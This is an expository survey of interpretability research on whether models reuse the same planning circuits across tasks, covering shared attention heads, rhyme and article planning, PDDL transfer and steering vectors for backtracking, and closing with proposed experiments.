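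Comparing puzzle solving with block naming could still mislead us. Naming a block is easier, so a slight general impairment might ruin puzzle solving while barely affecting naming. A harder control task would help, and so would patching. We could take two puzzles with the same blocks but different best first moves, and copy only the 20 heads' activations from the first puzzle to the second. If the model then makes the best first move for the first puzzle, the heads carry information about the plan. General damage would be unlikely to produce that move repeatedly.

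### Four degrees of sharing

If two tasks don't depend on the same parts, the model may still solve them in related ways.

| Degree of sharing | Effect on task B of disabling A's parts | What tracing both circuits would find |
|---|---|---|
| The same parts | Planning in B fails, but the control task survives | One set of heads or neurons at work in both tasks |
| The same algorithm in different parts | Little | Two sets that carry out the same steps in the same order |
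| A shared pattern only | Little | A common outline, such as choosing a target early, with different steps for reaching it |
| Unrelated mechanisms | Little | Nothing in common beyond what any two tasks share |

Disabling parts only identifies the top row, where both tasks use the same parts, so researchers have to trace and compare both circuits to tell the other rows apart. For example, the tree network that Brinkmann and colleagues analyzed climbs from the goal to the root, one parent per layer. If we also trained it on family trees written with people's names, it might learn a second set of heads that climbs the same way through names, which would be the same algorithm in different parts. If it instead merged sets of reachable people, as the networks of Saparov and colleagues do with nodes, the two methods would share only the general strategy of finding which branch contains the goal.

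Sharing between two practised tasks would not establish general planning either, since the shared parts might fail on a third task with other rules.

### Shared heads outside planning

Researchers developed much of this method on tasks unrelated to planning. In *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models*, Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2023) responded to the criticism that each circuit explains only the task it was found on. They compared two tasks in GPT2-Medium, an early language model. In one, the model reads that Matthew and Robert had fun at school and that Robert gave a ring to someone, and has to supply "Matthew". In the other, it reads about a blue pencil, a black necklace and a yellow lighter, and has to give the pencil's colour.

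The circuits for the names task and the colours task share 25 of 32 important heads (78 per cent). In both, some heads detect that a word has appeared twice, and later heads copy the answer from the list of candidates. The circuits differ in how the repeated word guides the copying. In the names task, three heads mark the repeated name as one to ignore, and a fourth makes it a less likely answer. In the colours task, three other heads direct the copying towards the object in the question.

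Merullo and colleagues checked the role of those three heads by stopping them from reading the question. Accuracy on the colours task fell from 49.6 to 35 per cent, close to guessing among three colours. Doing the same to three random heads from the same layers left accuracy at 49.9 per cent. They then adjusted four heads in the middle layers so that the colours circuit behaved like the names circuit, and accuracy rose to 93.7 per cent. This improvement is better evidence of a reusable mechanism than a loss would be, because many changes can break a circuit but few can improve it by that much.

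A count of shared heads can mislead, though. *Circuit Compositions* (2024) compares circuits for simple operations on sequences. The circuits for reversing, swapping and shifting share 36 to 42 per cent of their components, while most pairs of circuits share 20 to 30 per cent. Yet these three circuits did worse than the rest on tasks other than their own. One possible reason is that circuits can connect the same components differently. *Judge Circuits Explain Format-Induced Inconsistency in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) reports that tasks share many more components than connections between components.

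*Have Faith in Faithfulness* (2024) tests whether one task's circuit works on another task. Researchers replace all activations outside task A's circuit with activations from an altered input, then measure how much of the model's normal behaviour on task B remains. *Are Linguistic and Arithmetic Circuits Dissociated in LLMs?* (2026) divides this result by what B's own circuit achieves, because even that circuit rarely reproduces all of the model's behaviour. If B's own circuit preserved 80 per cent of the behaviour and A's preserved 20 per cent, the score would be 0.25. In *Have Faith in Faithfulness*, circuits for closely related tasks, such as naming a country's capital and naming the country from its capital, worked well on each other's tasks.

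A high score doesn't prove that two complete mechanisms are alike, according to *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?* (2025). A circuit can score well because it contains the parts that help with the other task, or because it leaves out parts that normally suppress the answer.

### Articles, verbs and rhymes

Hanna and Ameisen provide the most direct evidence on this question because they compared planning circuits across tasks inside the same models. They conclude that the models don't use one circuit for all planning tasks. On their account, whether a model plans in a given task depends on its size, the task's difficulty, how often the task comes up in training, and how much it matters for predicting text. Models therefore learn to plan one task at a time. A model may learn to choose "an" because it plans to say "accountant", but not learn to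 plan the end of a couplet, because articles are much more common than couplets and it lacks the capacity to learn both.

A pattern recurs in the circuits that work, in which features for the planned word activate other features that promote the words before it. The article and verb tasks fit this pattern closely enough to count as the same algorithm, implemented with different features because one that promotes "an" doesn't help choose "is". Couplets share at most the outline of this algorithm, because the Qwen-3 models usually pick up the rhyme only near the end of the line.

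The features for planned words are not specific to planning. The "accountant" feature seems to represent accountants wherever they come up, and in the Spanish task the features respond to the English word for the planned noun. Disabling the "accountant" feature would harm any sentence about accountants but would not affect a sentence about biologists, whether or not the model plans both in the same way. Any shared planning mechanism would have to be in whatever retrieves the word early or links it to the words before it.

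Hanna and Ameisen's method could miss such machinery because it breaks down the layers that process each token separately and takes the attention pattern as given. A shared attention mechanism that fetched the planned word in every task would therefore not appear as a separate component in their circuits. The five heads that Ma and Rui found carrying the rhyme to the line break in Gemma-3-27B would be good candidates for the reuse test. Researchers could disable them while the same model chose between "a" and "an" or wrote a formula whose ending it had to anticipate.

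Jacopin compared the attention heads that a small model, Llama 3.2 1B, uses for rhyming and for recalling facts. Five heads responded strongly to a change of rhyme in at least two of the four test poems, and none of them was among the ten most important for facts. The rhyme heads were also earlier in the network, at layer 7.4 of 16 on average, compared with 12.8 for the main fact heads. Jacopin concludes that the model commits early in both tasks but uses different heads to do so.

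Factual recall needs no planning, so in the reuse test it would be a control, not a second planning task. The result suggests that the rhyme heads aren't general-purpose, but it doesn't show whether another planning task would use them. The result also rests on little data. The model has 512 heads, and random sets of five and ten heads would have none in common about 90% of the time. The main head was different for each poem, and for one poem it was also the main head for factual recall. These heads may not carry a plan, since the steering worked only immediately before the rhyming word.

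### Predicting actions in nine domains

Two tasks could also share one component of planning, such as predicting what an action does. Shlomi, Levy and colleagues (2026), in *Textual Planning with Explicit Latent Transitions*, tested whether a learned predictor of this kind carries over between nine PDDL domains, including Blocksworld, Logistics, and Ferry.

Their system, EmbedPlan, uses a language model only to turn text into vectors. The model reads a description of the current state, such as which blocks are clear, and the system averages its final activations into one vector. The system makes another vector for the action. A trained network with fewer than 500,000 weights takes both vectors and predicts the vector of the next state. The system then ranks 128 real states by how close their vectors are to the prediction. Shlomi and colleagues counted how often the true next state came in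 the top five, which would happen 3.9 per cent of the time by chance.

| What the predictor trained on | True next state in the top five |
|---|---|
| Other actions in the same problems | 99.7% |
| Other problems in the same domain | 54.6% |
| Other problems in all nine domains at once | 37.2% |
| The eight other domains | 9.2% |
| One other domain | 6.6% |

Training on eight domains taught the predictor almost nothing about the ninth. The best transfer between single domains, 22.3 per cent, was from Ferry to Logistics, both of which involve moving things between places. Training on all nine domains together also gave worse results than training on each separately. If the predictor had found a structure the domains share, we might have expected the extra domains to help, although such a small network may have lacked the capacity to learn all nine.

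But these results are little evidence about planners, because EmbedPlan predicts single steps and leaves the choice of actions to an outside search program. Its text vectors are also frozen (not changed by training), and they capture the effects of actions poorly. Most of each description is the problem and the goal, which stay the same from one state to the next, so averaging over the text gives nearly the same vector each time. With one of the text encoders, the vectors for successive states had a cosine similarity of 0.997 to 0.999, where 1 means exactly the same direction. Listing the same facts in a different order moved the vector 1.13 times as far as carrying out an action did.

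Shlomi and colleagues tested how much the description of a state matters by giving the same small network different descriptions of the same states. On new problems in three familiar domains, the network ranked the true state in its top five 56.8 per cent of the time with frozen vectors from Llama-3.3-70B, and 79.4 per cent of the time with simple counts of short character sequences. A program that received the facts as symbols and inferred each action's effects scored 99.8 per cent. The frozen vectors were therefore the main obstacle, at least for new problems.

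The researchers didn't repeat the comparison on new domains. They offer two explanations for the failure there, but their experiments can't distinguish between them. The vectors may group states by wording rather than by the roles objects play, so the predictor has no information that picking up a block resembles boarding a car. Or the predictor may have learned the effects of actions in a form that suits only one domain. In either case, a network that plans can adapt its internal representations during training, and a language model that reads a PDDL file can look up what each action does, as Gemini 3.1 Pro could in the renamed competition tasks.

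### A common signal for reconsidering

Reasoning models often write "Wait" or "Hmm" partway through a problem, abandon their approach and try another, which researchers call backtracking. This is the closest written reasoning comes to a search program leaving one line of play for another, so an internal signal that triggered backtracking in every kind of problem would be part of a shared planning mechanism.

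Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Reasoning in Thinking Language Models via Steering Vectors*, looked for such signals in three small models trained to imitate the reasoning of the larger DeepSeek-R1. They used 500 tasks in ten categories, from mathematical logic to lateral thinking, and had GPT-4o label the passages where a model backtracked or expressed uncertainty. For each behaviour, they took the average activations where it occurred and subtracted the average over all the tasks, which gave a direction in activation space. On 50 new tasks, adding either direction made the models show that behaviour more, and subtracting it made them show it less.

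Venhoff and colleagues pooled all ten categories to calculate each direction, so a direction could blend signals that each matter for only some kinds of problem. One could test for reuse by calculating the direction from a single category, such as spatial puzzles, and applying it to another, such as probability problems.

Cheng, Sodagar and colleagues (2026), in *On the Interplay between Backtracking and Latent Confidence Directions in Reasoning Models*, came closer to that test. They used three open models with 32 billion weights and five sets of questions, three in mathematics and two in science and general knowledge. Whenever a model proposed an answer in its reasoning, they prompted it to rate its confidence from 0 to 9, then calculated the direction that separates high ratings from low ones. Directions from different question sets had a cosine similarity of at least 0.85. For each model,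 the best direction, which came from a single set, controlled backtracking on nearly every set better than that set's own direction did.

In Olmo 3 32B, the confidence direction affected both backtracking and the model's confidence rating, while a direction calculated from backtracking mainly affected backtracking. Switching from subtracting the confidence direction to adding it changed the probability of a word like "Wait" by 0.59 and the rating by 4.7 points. The backtracking direction changed that probability by 0.56 but the rating by only 1.1 points. The model's confidence in its answer therefore seems to help determine whether it backtracks, and to do so in much the same way in mathematics and science.

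The same parts seem to serve several subjects here, but what they control may be only loosely connected with planning. In 84 to 89 per cent of runs, the models proposed just one distinct answer and repeated it five to nine times on average before they stopped. Pushing a model towards confidence after one of its earlier proposals removed about four later proposals and 1,300 tokens, with little or no loss of accuracy. Much of the backtracking was therefore repeated checking of an answer the model already had, rather than a search among alternatives. Models may compare alternatives during the calculations before they propose an answer, but Cheng and colleagues did not examine this.

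A model may also represent the signal for backtracking before it learns to backtrack. In *Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Representations in Base Models*, Ward, Lin and colleagues (2025) ran the same reasoning texts through a reasoning model and through Llama-3.1-8B, the base model it was fine-tuned from. They calculated a direction from the base model's activations shortly before each instance of backtracking. Adding this direction to the reasoning model's activations made it backtrack, but adding it to the base model's never did. The direction worked much better than random noise, although noise also produced some extra "Wait"s. The reasoning training had apparently connected an existing representation to a new behaviour.

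Ward and colleagues think the direction is one of several components. It was active through much of the text and poorly predicted when the model would backtrack. They studied only one reasoning model, and they don't know what the direction represented before the reasoning training.

A signal that makes a model reconsider is only a small part of planning. The model still has to produce another approach and work out where it leads, and it could use different components for this in geometry and in chemistry. All these experiments used questions with a written answer, so none tested whether the signal works in a domain with its own rules of action, such as Sokoban.

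### One network, several games

The cleanest evidence would come from training one network on several planning games and comparing its internal computations in each. No published study seems to have done this. Bush and colleagues found signs of planning in Sokoban and Pac-Man agents, but those agents are separate networks. Cruz found an attention head that works at more than one depth in a network that plays only chess.

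The Sokoban network would be a convenient starting point, since researchers already know which channels store its plans and which weights extend them. One could train a network of the same design on ordinary Sokoban and on a version in which a pushed box slides until it hits something, with a mark on the board showing which rule applies. In both games the network must remember which way each box will go, so it might store those directions in the same channels. The weights that extend a route would have to differ, since the two kinds of push end in different places. Disabling the weights that matter for ordinary pushes would show how much the sliding game depends on them. Testing the network on a rule not used in training, such as boxes that always move two squares, would then show whether any shared channels or weights help with new games.

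Researchers could also test language models fine-tuned on PDDL problems. *A Close Look At World Model Recovery In Supervised Fine-Tuned LLM Planners* (2026) describes probing such models for whether particular facts about the current state are true. In a model trained on both Blocksworld and Ferry, researchers could train a probe to detect whether the hand is empty in Blocksworld, then test whether it detects an empty boat in Ferry. Both facts determine whether the next object can be picked up. If the probe worked in both domains, and editing the representation it reads changed the model's choice of action in both, the model would be using one representation for two sets of rules.
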